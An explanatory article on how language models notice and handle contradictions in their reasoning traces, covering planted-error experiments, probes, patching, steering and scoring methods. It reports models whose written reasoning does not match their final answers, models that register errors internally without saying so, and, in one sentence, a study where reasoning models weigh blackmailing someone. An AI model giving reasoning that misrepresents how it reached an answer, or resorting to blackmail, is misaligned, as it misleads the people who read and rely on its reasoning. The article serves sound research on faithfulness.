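# How language models detect and resolve contradictions in their own reasoning

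## What a contradiction in a model's reasoning is

A large language model is a program that continues text. Developers have trained many recent ones, called reasoning models, to write out their reasoning before giving a final answer. This written reasoning is called the reasoning trace. A contradiction arises when two claims that the model has written, has read or can infer cannot both be true. People often judge an answer by the reasoning trace, so it matters what a model does when the trace contradicts the answer or itself.

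In one problem from GSM8K, a standard collection of school word problems, Janet's ducks lay 16 eggs a day. She eats 3, bakes 4 into muffins and sells the rest at 2 dollars each. She therefore uses 7 eggs, sells 9 and makes 18 dollars a day. Suppose a model's reasoning trace for this problem contains the line 3 + 4 = 6.

The model may catch the error, write something like "wait, 3 + 4 is 7", redo the subtraction and answer 18. This is a spoken correction, and returning to an earlier step in this way is called backtracking. The model may instead carry the 6 through the remaining steps: 16 − 6 leaves 10 eggs, which sell for 20 dollars, so it answers 20. In a silent correction, the trace reaches 20 in the same way, but the final answer is 18 and the model never mentions a mistake.

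All of these happen in *Decoding the Critique Mechanism in Large Reasoning Models* (Phan, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026), which put false sums at the start of traces and let several open reasoning models continue. On the egg problem, R1-32B (a 32-billion-parameter model from the Chinese company DeepSeek) had 20 in its trace but answered 18, without mentioning the correction. On a lemonade problem where the false sum was 3 + 2 = 6, the same model wrote "Wait", added the costs again and changed its answer to the right one. On a problem about a weekly allowance, where the false line was 5 × 8 = 30, it checked its result of 70 by adding 70 and 30, got 100, and declared itself correct. This check could not catch the mistake, because 70 + 30 is 100 and the mistake was one step earlier.

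These are planted errors, meaning that an experimenter wrote them, while natural errors are those the model made itself. The distinction matters because silent corrections were common after planted errors but occurred in less than 2% of unaltered runs in the same experiments. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) reports none in natural traces except where the model had probably seen the problem in training.

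### How a false step becomes evidence

A model writes one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. At each step it computes P(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁), the probability of every token in its vocabulary given all the text so far. It picks one, adds it to the end, and runs again on the longer text. The question, the reasoning trace and the final answer therefore form a single sequence.

A model cannot erase a line of its reasoning. When it backtracks, it adds new text, and the old line stays in its input. Nothing in the trace marks who wrote each line, so an experimenter can insert 3 + 4 = 6 and have the model continue as if it had written the sum itself. Once the trace contains "she uses 6 eggs", the most likely next step is 16 − 6, because later steps in written solutions nearly always build on earlier ones.

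Repeating an error makes a model less likely to recover from it. In *Dissociation of Faithful and Unfaithful Reasoning in LLMs*, Yee, Li and colleagues (2024) altered single numbers in correct solutions and let GPT-4 finish them. GPT-4 recovered most often when the correct number appeared earlier in the text, and least often when the false number already appeared twice. GPT-4 is an old model, but this ordering is roughly what one would expect from any system that predicts text from the preceding text.

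If each step of a model's reasoning succeeded with a fixed probability p, independently of the others, a run of t steps would contain no errors with probability pᵗ. At 99% per step, that probability falls to one half after about 69 steps. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun et al., 2025) tested whether p stays fixed when a model's earlier answers contain mistakes. Models kept a running sum over many turns, looking up each number in a list they were given. The study altered the history so that a chosen share of the earlier answers was wrong. Accuracy at turn 100 fell as that share rose, even in models with more than 200 billion parameters, and this drop was in addition to the ordinary decline with longer text.

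Qwen3 models with their reasoning mode switched on were the exception, holding steady even when every earlier answer was false. They were mostly avoiding the bad history, since the set-up removed the traces of earlier turns and the new traces did not refer back to the old answers. The result is therefore less reassuring for the egg problem, where the false line is inside the current trace and harder to avoid.

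With reasoning switched off, a model can consistently continue from an error in its own history instead of correcting it. In *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability*, Serval (2026) had Qwen3-8B number a long series of records, then added 10 to one of the numbers in the model's history. In all 20 runs, the model was still counting from the false value 16 to 20 steps later. Adding a line with the true count before each new record returned the model to the correct count within two steps, again in all 20 runs. Counting only requires adding one to the previous number, so simple pattern continuation would explain the result.

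### What can conflict with what

No two lines disagree in the trace that ends in 20 dollars, because the rest follows once 3 + 4 = 6 is assumed. The false line conflicts only with the sum the model would get if it did the addition again, which isn't written in the trace. It therefore helps to specify which two claims conflict in each case, because detecting each conflict requires something different.

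| The pair | With the eggs | What noticing it takes |
|---|---|---|
| Two written steps | "3 + 4 = 6", and further down "she uses 7 eggs" | Comparing two places in the trace |
| A written step and a result the model can compute | "3 + 4 = 6", with every later line built on it | Redoing the sum |
| A step and the prompt | The trace has 15 eggs, the question has 16 | Looking back at the question |
| Text and memory | The prompt defines a dozen as ten | Recalling what training taught |
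| The trace and the final answer | The trace ends in 20, the answer is 18 | Comparing the answer with the working |

Models can write steps that conflict even when the question is very easy. In *Self-Contradictory Reasoning Evaluation and Detection*, Liu, Sanyal and colleagues (2023) asked models who "she" is in a sentence where a cleaner gets mad at a farmer "because she brought lots of dirt". One reply stated that the farmer brought the dirt and then concluded that "she" was the cleaner. Their definition of self-contradictory reasoning also covers sound reasoning with a wrong answer and faulty reasoning with a right one. On 50 such pronoun questions, with no worked examples and the answer requested before the reasoning, they counted 28% of GPT-3.5's replies and 10% of Claude 3 Opus's as self-contradictory. The sample is small, and the models date from 2022 to 2024. The definition excludes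 the egg trace that ends in 20 and gives 20 as the answer, because its reasoning and answer are both wrong. That suits a study of whether reasoning supports answers, but it would miss cases where a model fails to use arithmetic it can do.

In *The Validation Gap*, Bertolazzi, Mondorf and colleagues (2025) gave four small models (1.5 to 3.8 billion parameters) solutions such as "5 + 8 = 16. Thus, Jane has 16 apples." All four models could complete the sums correctly every time but had great difficulty recognising that the solutions were wrong.

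A context-memory conflict, in which a text contradicts what the model remembers, can only occur if the model already knows the fact, so experiments need to check for that knowledge first. Luo, Rath and colleagues (2026), in *Choosing a Side is not Enough*, kept only questions that each of their five models answered correctly at least 80% of the time unaided. They then supplied documents arguing for a wrong answer.

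### Three questions about any conflict

Does the model register the conflict internally? Does it say so? And which claim does its answer follow?

"Register" here means only that the numbers inside the model differ systematically when the conflict is present, which doesn't imply that the model is aware of it. "Say" means that the model mentions the conflict in words, whether in the trace or in the reply, and the difference matters because a user may see the reply without the trace. To tell which claim the model "follows", one compares its final answer with the answer each claim would lead to. The model can follow a false claim because it comes first (primacy), comes last (recency), or stands out through repetition, detail or a recent date (salience).

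Anyone with the full text can check what a model wrote and which claim it followed. Researchers have to examine the model's internal computations to find out what it detected, and outsiders can do that only if the developer has released the model's parameters. This is the main reason so much of the evidence comes from small open models.

### Looking inside a model

A model turns each token into a list of numbers, which each layer of the model revises in turn. A token's list at a given layer is called a hidden state. Qwen3-4B has 36 layers and 2,560 numbers per hidden state (Goel, Bandyopadhyay and Shenk, 2026, *The Knowing-Saying Gap*). After the last layer, the model converts the list into probabilities for the next token. A hidden state's contents depend on its layer. Bertolazzi and colleagues found that when a small Qwen model reads "5 + 8", the correct sum can be read only from the later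 layers.

Within a layer, attention heads carry information from earlier tokens to the current one. Each head assigns weights to the earlier tokens and takes more information from those with higher weights. In the same small model, one head in layer 12 links the digits of the final answer to the matching digits of the sum. When both numbers are 13, the weights are high for both digits, but when one is 16 and the other is 13, they are high only for the shared 1. Bertolazzi and colleagues call such components consistency heads. These heads respond to two 16s in the same way as to two 13s, which helps explain why an error that appears in both places goes undetected.

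A probe is a simple classifier that researchers train on hidden states. They collect hidden states from many texts with a false step and many without, label them, and fit one weight per number in the hidden state (2,560 for Qwen3-4B), plus a constant, so that the weighted total separates the two groups. Given a new hidden state, the probe returns a score, such as 0.9 for "probably contains an error". A probe that works shows that the hidden states contain information about errors. It doesn't show whether the model uses that information, which is what much of the disagreement in this field is about.

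The usual measure of a probe is its AUROC, the chance that it scores a random positive case above a random negative one. Suppose a probe for wrong steps gives two wrong steps scores of 0.9 and 0.4, and two right steps scores of 0.6 and 0.2. The wrong step has the higher score in three of the four pairings, so the AUROC is 0.75. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1.0. How often the probe is right depends on where one sets the cut-off, so an AUROC of 0.95 does not mean that it is right 95% of the time.

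Researchers use patching to learn what a hidden state or a head causes. It takes three runs. Bertolazzi and colleagues first ran a model on a text where only the sum was wrong, which it could recognise as invalid, and stored the output of six consistency heads. Then they ran it on a text with the same wrong number in both places, which it tended to accept. When they reran the second text with the stored outputs swapped in, the model became much better at rejecting the solution, so these heads strongly affect whether it accepts a solution. A failed patch is harder to interpret, because it may have disrupted the computation around it.

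Steering adds a fixed direction v to the model's hidden states as it writes, changing a state h to h + αv, where α sets the strength and sign. Phan and colleagues computed v by subtracting the average hidden state over ordinary correct answers from the average over silently corrected ones. On GSM8K problems with planted errors, Qwen3-4B got 77% right without steering, nearly 90% when they added v, and slightly over 50% when they subtracted it.

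### Where the answers come apart

A model can register a problem in its reasoning without reporting it. In *Hidden Error Awareness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Yuan, Su and colleagues (2026) trained a probe on Qwen2.5-3B's hidden states to predict whether a trace for a mathematics problem had gone wrong. The probe reached an AUROC of 0.95, but very little of this information showed in the model's stated confidence, which averaged 4.55 out of 5 for wrong traces and 4.87 for correct ones. The title's "awareness" overstates the result, because the probe learned to predict wrong answers and may be detecting general signs of a shaky computation rather than a particular false step.

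Registering a contradiction also doesn't determine which claim the model's answer will follow. Goel and colleagues planted wrong intermediate results in chains of arithmetic and tested five set-ups of small Qwen and Llama models. In every set-up, probes distinguished the corrupted chains from the clean ones with an AUROC above 0.98. But the same probes were close to chance at predicting which corrupted chains would end in a wrong answer.

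A model can express doubt without having found a real error. In an example from Phan and colleagues, Qwen3-4B checked a correct solution to a problem about buying CDs and reported an error that was not there. In another, the researchers added "Wait" after the false egg sum. R1-32B continued with "that doesn't seem right", went over the same figures, and confirmed 20 dollars. Its final answer was still 18, so the error stayed in the reasoning but did not carry over into the answer.

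The opposite failure is to point out a conflict and then side with the wrong claim. Luo and colleagues call this flagged adoption and saw it most in Gemini and Qwen models, which noted that a document contradicted their prior knowledge but still gave the document's answer. More often, the models adopted the document's answer without comment. Luo and colleagues describe this silent adoption as never registering the conflict, but they scored only written text, so they could not tell whether a model had detected a conflict without mentioning it. Gemini and the two open-weight models noted the conflict more often in the reasoning trace than in the justification the user sees, while Claude noted it more often in the justification.

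A correct answer doesn't prove that the model detected a contradiction. It could reach 18 dollars by solving the egg problem again from scratch, without ever comparing the result with its trace.

The three answers can still be statistically related. In all five of Luo and colleagues' models, replies that flagged the conflict were much more likely to keep the correct answer.

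## Planting a contradiction and scoring the response

Researchers usually study how a model handles a contradiction by planting one in its reasoning trace and letting the model continue. Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, devised the method to find out whether a model uses its written reasoning or settles on an answer beforehand. They had a 175-billion-parameter model reason through multiple-choice questions from eight tests. A second model then rewrote one sentence of each trace to include a mistake, and the first model continued from that sentence to an answer.

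In one question, 30% of "Huhulians" own at least one TV, and 24% of those owners have at least four. The right answer is 24% of 30%, or 7.2%. After the second model changed 24% to 20%, the first model continued with the changed figure, calculated 6%, which was not among the options, and chose 4.67%.

Lanham and colleagues scored each test from 0 (mistakes never changed the answer) to 1 (they always did). Algebra problems scored 0.52 and easy science questions 0.07. The model could already answer 96% of those science questions without writing any reasoning, so it had little need for the reasoning. When an answer doesn't change, the model may have caught the mistake, or it may never have relied on the sentence containing it. Studies of contradictions have to separate these two cases, and many later refinements are designed to do so.

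### Choosing problems and making pairs

The tester starts with problems that the model solves when no error is planted. *Mechanistic Evidence for Faithfulness Decay in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) describes this as standard practice. If the model cannot solve the egg problem on its own, the tester cannot tell whether planting "3 + 4 = 6" caused a wrong answer. Yee and colleagues also read the traces and discarded those that reached the right answer through faulty reasoning.

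How often a model recovers from a planted error depends heavily on the problem's difficulty, even among problems it can solve, so its recovery rate on easy arithmetic is a poor guide to its rate on hard arithmetic. In *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, Jia and Mu (2026) kept the problems that Gemma-2-9B (a 9-billion-parameter model from Google) solved in at least three steps. They changed one step, deleted everything after it and let the model continue. The model then gave a wrong answer in 4% of cases on GSM8K, 22% on MMLU (exam questions from many subjects) and 41% on BIG-Bench Hard (a collection of difficult reasoning tasks). Because the planted errors were numerical in GSM8K but verbal in the other two, Jia and Mu also planted number errors in multi-step arithmetic from BIG-Bench Hard, and the model gave a wrong answer in 65% of those cases.

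Hard problems can also cause failures unrelated to the planted error. The model's one right answer may have been lucky, and a second attempt might fail without any interference. Each corrupted trace therefore needs a matched clean one. For the egg problem, the two traces would be identical up to the sum, where one has 7 and the other 6, and both would stop there. Goel and colleagues generated 500 problems from templates, made 500 clean traces and 900 corrupted ones, and counted a failure only if the model had answered the clean version correctly. *How Well Can Reasoning Models Identify and Recover from Unhelpful Thoughts?* (2025) instead compares runs that start from a planted thought with undisturbed runs, so the difference between them also includes any effect of continuing text that the model did not write.

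The tester can create the error with a rule or with another model. Rules such as "add 1" or "multiply by 10" give the tester exact control. Phan and colleagues had GPT-5 write the opening of a solution, make an arithmetic slip at the earliest plausible step, and stop without hinting at it. Errors written by a model read more naturally but need checking. Lanham and colleagues found that their second model produced a plausible mistake at least 80% of the time, which leaves up to a fifth of cases in doubt. The tester must also check, as Yee and colleagues did by hand, that the error would change the answer if the model carried it through, because otherwise a correct answer doesn't show that the model recovered.

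### Choices that change the result

Testers plant errors mainly because they then know exactly where each one is. But a model may react differently to its own mistakes. In *Synthetic Error Injection Fails to Elicit Self-Correction In Language Models*, Wu, Kapur and colleagues (2025) trained three small models to write "Ah! I made a mistake" after planted errors. They then cut solutions off right after the first error, which was either planted or made naturally by a twin model trained only on correct solutions. On small Sudoku puzzles, the Qwen2.5 model flagged 94% of the planted errors and 8% of the natural ones.

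On multiplication, the rate for Gemma-3 fell from 83% on planted errors to 20% on natural ones, even though the program that planted the errors could reproduce 99% of the natural ones exactly. Since the wrong numbers looked the same, the drop was presumably due to where they occurred. The program planted errors at random steps, while natural errors happen at steps where a model is prone to go wrong. These models had learned to flag errors from planted examples, so the gap may be smaller in models without that training.

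Planted text can also look out of place. In *Thought Branches*, Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) inserted sentences into traces in which reasoning models were deciding whether to blackmail someone. Handwritten sentences meant to discourage blackmail had little effect. Sentences of the same kind had a much larger effect when the researchers picked them from many samples the model itself had generated at that point. Macar and colleagues warn that artificial text can trigger error correction. If it does, experiments with planted errors may overstate how often models catch their own errors. Researchers could instead have the model repeat a step until it makes an error unprompted, but that works only for steps it sometimes gets wrong.

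The tester can also put the error in the user's message instead of the model's own turn. Tsui (2025), in *Self-Correction Bench*, did both, to separate errors that a model cannot correct from errors that it merely does not correct. After "The answer is 3" in its own reply to 1 + 1, a model may simply stop, but when the user writes the same line it may object. Tsui's measure is

blind spot = 1 − (accuracy with the error in the model's turn) / (accuracy with the error in the user's turn).

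A hypothetical model that reached the right answer 80% of the time with the error in the user's turn and 28% with it in its own would have a blind spot of 1 − 0.28/0.80 = 0.65. Across 14 open models without reasoning training, Tsui found an average of 0.645. Tsui acknowledges that the comparison can't separate the effect of the error's apparent author from that of the position in the conversation, because the model starts a fresh reply after a user's error but continues mid-reply after its own. Natural errors were again harder to catch. When Tsui presented models' own uncorrected mistakes as a user's, the models caught only 4% to 11% of them.

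A warning seems to affect how models correct errors more than how often they correct them. Yee and colleagues added "being careful to notice and fix any mistakes" to the instruction. Total recoveries rose slightly in GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus, with no detectable rise in Llama-3 70B, but all three models made more spoken corrections and generally fewer silent ones. Adding ten random typos before the error had a bigger effect on total recoveries than the warning did, perhaps because a wrong number is more likely in sloppy text.

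All three models also recovered more often from larger errors: they did better when Yee and colleagues added 101 to a number than when they added 1. In the extra recoveries, GPT-4 mentioned the error, whereas Claude 3 Opus corrected it without comment. A test that counted only explicit corrections would have missed Claude's improvement.

Evidence on how an error's position matters is harder to interpret. In *Not All Errors Are Created Equal* (2025), a wrong number cut Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy on GSM8K by 15% when it was in the second of four steps and by 52% when it was in the last. The paper attributes this to models becoming more committed to their reasoning as they go. But a wrong number in the last step is practically the answer, and the model has no steps left in which to notice it. *Lost at the Beginning of Reasoning* (2025) seems to point the other way, since it reports a substantial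 drop in accuracy from a slightly altered first step. However, that "first step" was the conclusion of a correct solution, which the researchers altered and moved to the front. A fair comparison of positions would have to hold constant the number of remaining steps and the difficulty of the altered step.

The tester also decides what follows the error. Jia and Mu cut the trace right after it. A tester could instead leave the old lines in place, so that "she uses 7 eggs" contradicts 3 + 4 = 6, or rewrite them so that the trace continues from the error to 10 eggs and 20 dollars. Only the trace that keeps the old lines contains two lines that disagree. Goel and colleagues used the rewriting approach in *Can Large Reasoning Models Improve Accuracy on Mathematical Tasks Using Flawed Thinking?* (2025), for which GPT-4o-mini wrote flawed openings to 100 mathematics problems, each with one subtle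 error and steps that follow logically from it.

### Continuing and scoring

The model then continues from the altered trace. Most closed models do not let outsiders write the start of a reply, as Tsui notes, which is another reason so much of the evidence comes from open models. The trace should stay open so that the model can still correct itself in words. When Phan and colleagues closed it right after the false sum, Qwen3-4B's silent corrections on GSM8K rose from 20% to 81% of runs. Part of that increase is an artefact, because any correction after the trace closes counts as silent.

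Scoring the answer is easy, but it is hard to tell whether the model stated its correction or made it silently. Jia and Mu first searched for words such as "wait" and "actually", but some of the planted text contained such words. They then had a language model judge the traces and tried four wordings of its instructions. Among runs with a right answer, the judge labelled between 4% and 89% as silent corrections, depending on the wording. Two people who labelled 500 runs by hand agreed 97% of the time. Their agreed labels matched the original judge's only 76% of the time, mostly because the judge had labelled silent corrections as stated. Yee and colleagues could not build an accurate automatic judge and labelled their transcripts by hand. Rates of silent correction from different studies are comparable only if the studies use the same scoring rules.

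Judges also need to be tested on known errors. *Does CoT-Pass@k Really Check the CoT?* (2026) describes a test with 720 solutions, each in an unedited version and four damaged copies. In one of the copies, the same wrong number replaces the right answer everywhere, so the reasoning still supports its conclusion. A judge that only compares the reasoning with the conclusion would accept this copy.

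### Other explanations for a right answer

When a model reaches the right answer without stating a correction, Jia and Mu call it "silent bypass", which suggests that the model ignored the false step, while Phan and colleagues call it hidden self-correction, which suggests that the model noticed it. The behaviour is consistent with either interpretation, so researchers have tried to rule out alternative explanations.

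One possible explanation for silent corrections is that the model remembers the answer, since GSM8K has been public for years. To test this, Phan and colleagues had GPT-5 rewrite the problems with new numbers and stories. For example, a problem about Janet's ducks became one about Carlos, who picks 30 oranges from his orchard, keeps 6, juices 8 and sells the rest for $1 each. Silent corrections remained common, occurring in about 70% of runs for three R1 models from DeepSeek and 49% for Qwen3-4B. This rules out remembered answers, but the models may still have been familiar with this kind of problem, because the rewritten versions kept the original solution steps.

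The model may also ignore the trace and solve the problem afresh. Jia and Mu try to prevent this by making the model continue mid-trace instead of asking for the answer in a new turn, but the question is still in the context. Phan and colleagues hid the question, leaving only the corrupted trace, and R1-32B's silent corrections fell only from 74% to 67%. However, the trace in their example still states that Janet eats 3 eggs and uses 4 for muffins, so the model could redo the sum from there. Without those quantities, the model would have nothing to correct the error with, so hiding the question cannot show whether it corrects the trace or solves the problem afresh.

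Probes can also rely on shortcuts, such as spotting long numbers if corrupted traces tend to contain them. Goel and colleagues trained probes on four types of error and tested them on the fifth. The AUROC stayed above 0.91 for every held-out type in every model, even when the wrong number was off by only 1. This rules out cues specific to one type of error, but all five types may share other cues. For example, a wrong number is usually less predictable from the preceding text than the right one.

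The model may also interpret the answer options differently from the tester. For instance, *The Logic Chain Breaking Point* (Islam, Ameen and Hamid, 2026) scored "Indeterminate" as the right response to contradictory premises without telling the models so. Defining the label in the prompt would remove the ambiguity but also warn the model that contradictions may occur.

### A scoring example with invented numbers

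Suppose a tester gives a model 200 corrupted traces and 200 matched clean ones. All the counts below are invented.

| Response | Corrupted traces | Clean traces |
|---|---|---|
| Reports an error, right answer | 70 (spoken corrections) | 18 |
| Reports no error, right answer | 50 (silent corrections) | 172 |
| Reports an error, wrong answer | 10 (failures) | 6 |
| Reports no error, wrong answer | 70 (failures) | 4 |

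- Detection rate: (70 + 10) / 200 = 40%
- False-alarm rate: (18 + 6) / 200 = 12%
- Recovery rate: (70 + 50) / 200 = 60%

Recovery is higher than detection here because it includes errors the model corrected without reporting them. The ten cases in which the model reported the error but still answered incorrectly count towards detection only. The model is right 95% of the time on clean traces, so the planted errors lower its accuracy by 35 percentage points.

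The false-alarm rate determines how much a reported error can be trusted. If 5% of traces in ordinary use contained an error, then in 1,000 traces the model would report 20 of the 50 real errors and raise 114 false alarms on the other 950, so only 15% of its reports would be right. A checker with a high detection rate can have the same problem. In *Detection Is Not Enough* (2026), an external checker rejected 83.6% of wrong GSM8K traces but also 45.5% of correct ones, so it was only 1.8 times as likely to reject a wrong trace as a correct one.

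### What 0 out of 20 means

Many experiments have far fewer trials. Islam and colleagues ran 20 per condition. If a model corrects the error in none of 20 trials, the observed rate is 0%, and the textbook margin of error, 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n), is also zero. That margin is wrong, because 20 trials cannot establish that the model never corrects the error.

The 95% Wilson interval avoids the problem by computing the margin from each possible true rate instead of the observed one. It includes every true rate p that lies within 1.96 standard errors of the observed result. For 0 out of 20, the upper end is where

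p = 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/20).

Squaring both sides and dividing by p gives p = 3.84(1 − p)/20, so p = 3.84/23.84, or about 16%. A model with a true correction rate of 16% would score 0 out of 20 about 3% of the time. The upper end falls to 9% with 40 trials and to 2% with 200. The same calculation applies to perfect scores, so the 20 of 20 runs in which Serval's model continued from the false count are compatible with a true rate as low as 84%.

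All this assumes the trials are independent. Jia and Mu could get up to 15 runs from one problem by varying the error and its position, and runs on the same problem are likely to succeed or fail together. Three hundred runs from 20 problems are therefore weaker evidence than 300 runs from 300 problems, although the formula gives both the same interval.

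## Whether models say that something is inconsistent

The most direct way to test whether a model can recognise an inconsistency is to show it some reasoning and ask. In a study begun in 2023, Liu and colleagues did this with GPT-4, then one of the strongest models. In one of their examples, the question is who "he" is in "The driver offered a ride to the teacher but he refused the offer." The reasoning mentions the teacher's refusal but concludes that "he" is the driver, and the model checking this reasoning replies that it looks fine.

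Liu and colleagues had GPT-4 judge whether 353 replies that GPT-3.5 had written to such questions were self-contradictory. They scored its judgments by F1, which combines precision P (the share of flagged replies that really were self-contradictory) with recall R (the share of self-contradictory replies that it flagged): F1 = 2PR / (P + R). GPT-4 scored 25.3% when asked a yes-or-no question and 52.2% when it looked for specific fallacies one at a time. Four students scored 66.7% on a sample of 150.

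Even the better of GPT-4's scores is poor. Liu and colleagues labelled 129 of the 353 replies self-contradictory, so a detector that flagged every reply would have had 36.5% precision, 100% recall and an F1 of about 53.5%. But their label is broad. Two thirds of the 129 replies assumed their conclusion, as in "Since the analyst is the one who needed to make a deposit", which was used to conclude that "she" is the analyst. That is bad reasoning, but no two claims in it conflict. Only about one of the 129 contained steps that contradicted each other, so the result is almost no evidence of whether GPT-4 could spot a real contradiction.

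### A chain of rules with its middle denied

Later researchers built the contradictions themselves, so they knew whether one was there. Islam and colleagues tested sixteen open models this way in November 2026, using logic puzzles. Seven were instruction-tuned models, which developers train to answer requests directly, and nine were reasoning models.

Each puzzle has five rules that form a chain, from "if X₀ then X₁" to "if X₄ then X₅". It also includes an irrelevant rule and states that X₀ is true and that X₂ is false. The model is asked whether X₅ is true. The premises are inconsistent because X₀ and the first two rules imply that X₂ is true. A model that never checks this result against the denial of X₂ follows the rest of the chain and answers "True". Islam and colleagues denied X₂ rather than X₅ so that a model couldn't find the conflict just by matching the denial to the question. They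 used random strings in place of the X's, ran 20 puzzles with the denial before the rules and 20 with it after, and counted "Indeterminate" as correct.

The five small instruction-tuned models got every contradictory puzzle wrong, usually by answering "True". Two larger ones, with 24 and 27 billion parameters, were tested on a longer series with up to 128 irrelevant rules and got one of 640 puzzles right. All seven made no mistakes on consistent chains of 128 steps, but the correct answer to every consistent puzzle was "True". A program that always printed "True" would therefore have had the same perfect score on those chains while getting every contradictory puzzle wrong. The instruction-tuned models also had only 128 tokens for each reply, which left little room to reason through a puzzle.

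The reasoning models had thousands of tokens and scored between 7.5% and 72.5% overall. Eight of the nine had usable results for both positions. Six of these scored as follows:

| Reasoning model | Denial before the rules | Denial after the rules |
|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 55% | 90% |
| Gemma-4-E2B | 50% | 85% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 50% | 75% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 25% | 60% |
| gpt-oss-20B | 75% | 70% |
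| Gemma-4-12B | 10% | 5% |

Four of the small models did better when the denial came last. DeepSeek-R1 14B and one of two set-ups of Phi-4-reasoning-plus, which are not in the table, did better when it came first, so the order had no consistent effect. The individual figures are also imprecise because there were only 20 puzzles. A score of 55% has a 95% confidence interval of 34% to 74%, and a score of 90% has one of 70% to 97%. Gemma-4-12B's results for the two orders differ by a single puzzle.

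A more serious problem is that the models were never told that "Indeterminate" covers inconsistent premises. Their instructions were to rely only on the rules and to finish with one of the three words. A model could detect the conflict, treat the denial as a mistake, and answer "True". That answer is even defensible in classical logic, where contradictory premises imply every statement. Islam and colleagues accept that they cannot tell from their scores whether a model detected the contradiction.

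The scoring can also give credit to a model that never notices that the premises conflict. If a model accepts "X₂ is false" and rejects what the chain implies about X₂, the rule "if X₂ then X₃" implies nothing about X₃. X₅ could then be true or false, so "Indeterminate" is the natural answer. A model could get every puzzle right this way. Such reasoning might also explain the placement effect in the four small models, if they give more weight to whatever they read last. The traces might show whether a model noticed the conflict, but the scoring removed them and used only the final word.

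The near-zero scores show that the instruction-tuned models gave users no sign of the conflict. The reasoning models' partial scores are much harder to interpret, and the 72.5% score is not a detection rate.

### Solving a case and checking it

A model may fail to mention a contradiction because it cannot recognise one, or because it is doing another task. In *Solving Versus Verifying*, Sadowski and Chudziak (2026) separated these two causes by giving six models the same tax cases twice, once to solve and once to check.

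Sadowski and Chudziak started from 91 short cases in US federal income tax with known answers. In one, Alice earned $39,212 in 2017, her husband Bob earned nothing, and the two file separately, so Alice owes $6,621. To make the case contradictory, they inserted the sentence "Alice and Bob file jointly in 2017" and left the original statement in place. They took each inserted sentence from a fixed table of opposites and placed it at least one sentence away from the fact it denied. They reviewed every case by hand and kept the 108 in which the inserted sentence directly denied a stated fact about marital status, filing status or dependents.

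When solving, a model had to return a dollar amount, or null if the facts did not determine the answer. An answer within 10% of the true liability counted as right. When checking, the model chose one of three labels without calculating anything: no defect, a missing fact, or a contradiction.

| Model | Right on clean cases | Returns null on contradictory cases | Reports the contradiction when checking | Reports a contradiction in clean cases |
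|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 96.7% | 1.2% | 77.2% | 5.5% |
| Qwen3.7-Plus | 93.4% | 14.8% | 75.3% | 0.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 91.6% | 4.6% | 79.9% | 0.0% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 89.4% | 0.0% | 83.0% | 4.4% |
| GPT-5.2 | 29.7% | 7.4% | 68.5% | 0.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 17.9% | 43.2% | 77.2% | 4.4% |

Models flag contradictions far more often when asked to check for them than when solving a case. Kimi K2.5 never withheld an answer because of a contradiction, but it reported 83% of the same contradictions when asked to look for them. GPT-5 mini calculated $6,621 for the contradictory version of Alice's case, but when asked to check the case, it reported that the couple could not file both jointly and separately. The four models with high accuracy on clean cases gave the original answer to 63–76% of the contradictory ones, which their accuracy alone would not have suggested.

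Part of the gap may come from the format. A checking model can infer from its list of labels that contradictions are possible. A solving model can return only a number or null, so it cannot add "assuming they file separately", and the person who receives a number learns nothing about the conflict. Because Sadowski and Chudziak did not record the traces, their results cannot distinguish a model that noticed the conflict and chose one interpretation from a model that missed it.

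The models were more careful about missing facts than about contradictions. When Sadowski and Chudziak removed an amount such as Alice's income, the six models returned null in 27–92% of cases and almost never gave the original answer. They suggest that a missing fact stops the calculation, whereas a contradiction gives the model two values, and it can continue with either. This is plausible, but they removed only numbers and contradicted only categories, so the kind of fact may explain some of the difference.

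Some contradictions were also easier to recognise than others. As checkers, the four accurate models caught 95–97% of conflicts between joint and separate filing, but only 30–59% of conflicts between having a child and having no dependents. A child counts as a dependent only if it meets certain conditions, so both statements can be true, and some of the apparent misses are probably correct.

It is unclear whether step-by-step reasoning helps models report contradictions. Four of the six models reason before they answer, and these are the same four that did well on clean cases. Three of them returned null on fewer than 5% of contradictory cases, against 43% for Claude Sonnet 4.6, which answered directly. This gap is weak evidence against reasoning, because Claude's nulls probably reflected uncertainty about its calculations. It also returned null on 16.5% of the clean cases, and the typical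 size of its errors was about the same with or without a contradiction. In the logic puzzles, the reasoning models did better than the others, but they also had far more room to write. Neither study ran the same model with reasoning switched on and off, which would be needed to settle the question.

Asking a model to solve the case again works much less well than asking it to check for contradictions. Sadowski and Chudziak ran the four accurate models three times and treated any disagreement between the answers as a warning, which caught only 11–35% of the contradictions. Some of the models ran at a setting that makes repeated answers nearly identical, so more varied runs might catch more. Sadowski and Chudziak also tried a single checking call, replacing the answer with null whenever the model reported a contradiction. This raised the share of contradictory cases without an answer to 70–83%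 across all six models and lowered accuracy on clean cases by at most 5.1 percentage points. The check works only because it ignores the "missing" label, which the models applied to 80% of clean cases.

### Frontier models and impossible problems

Neither the logic puzzles nor the tax cases involved the strongest models of late 2026. Yang and Wang (2026) tested several of these models, including OpenAI's GPT-6-Astra and Anthropic's Fable 5.1 and Opus 5.5, in *Language models can notice an impossible engineering problem*. They gave 14 models 30 pairs of mechanics problems. One problem in each pair was sound, and the other had a single altered value or assumption that made it physically impossible. The prompt didn't warn that some problems were impossible, but every reply had to end with a status of "solved" or "cannot solve".

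In one pair, a loaded beam lies on a bed that can push it up but cannot hold it down. The loads lift the beam's left end by 3.49 mm. The sound version gives a gauge reading that matches this, but in the impossible version the left end moves down by 2.84 mm. No two sentences contradict each other, so a model has to work out the mechanics to detect the conflict.

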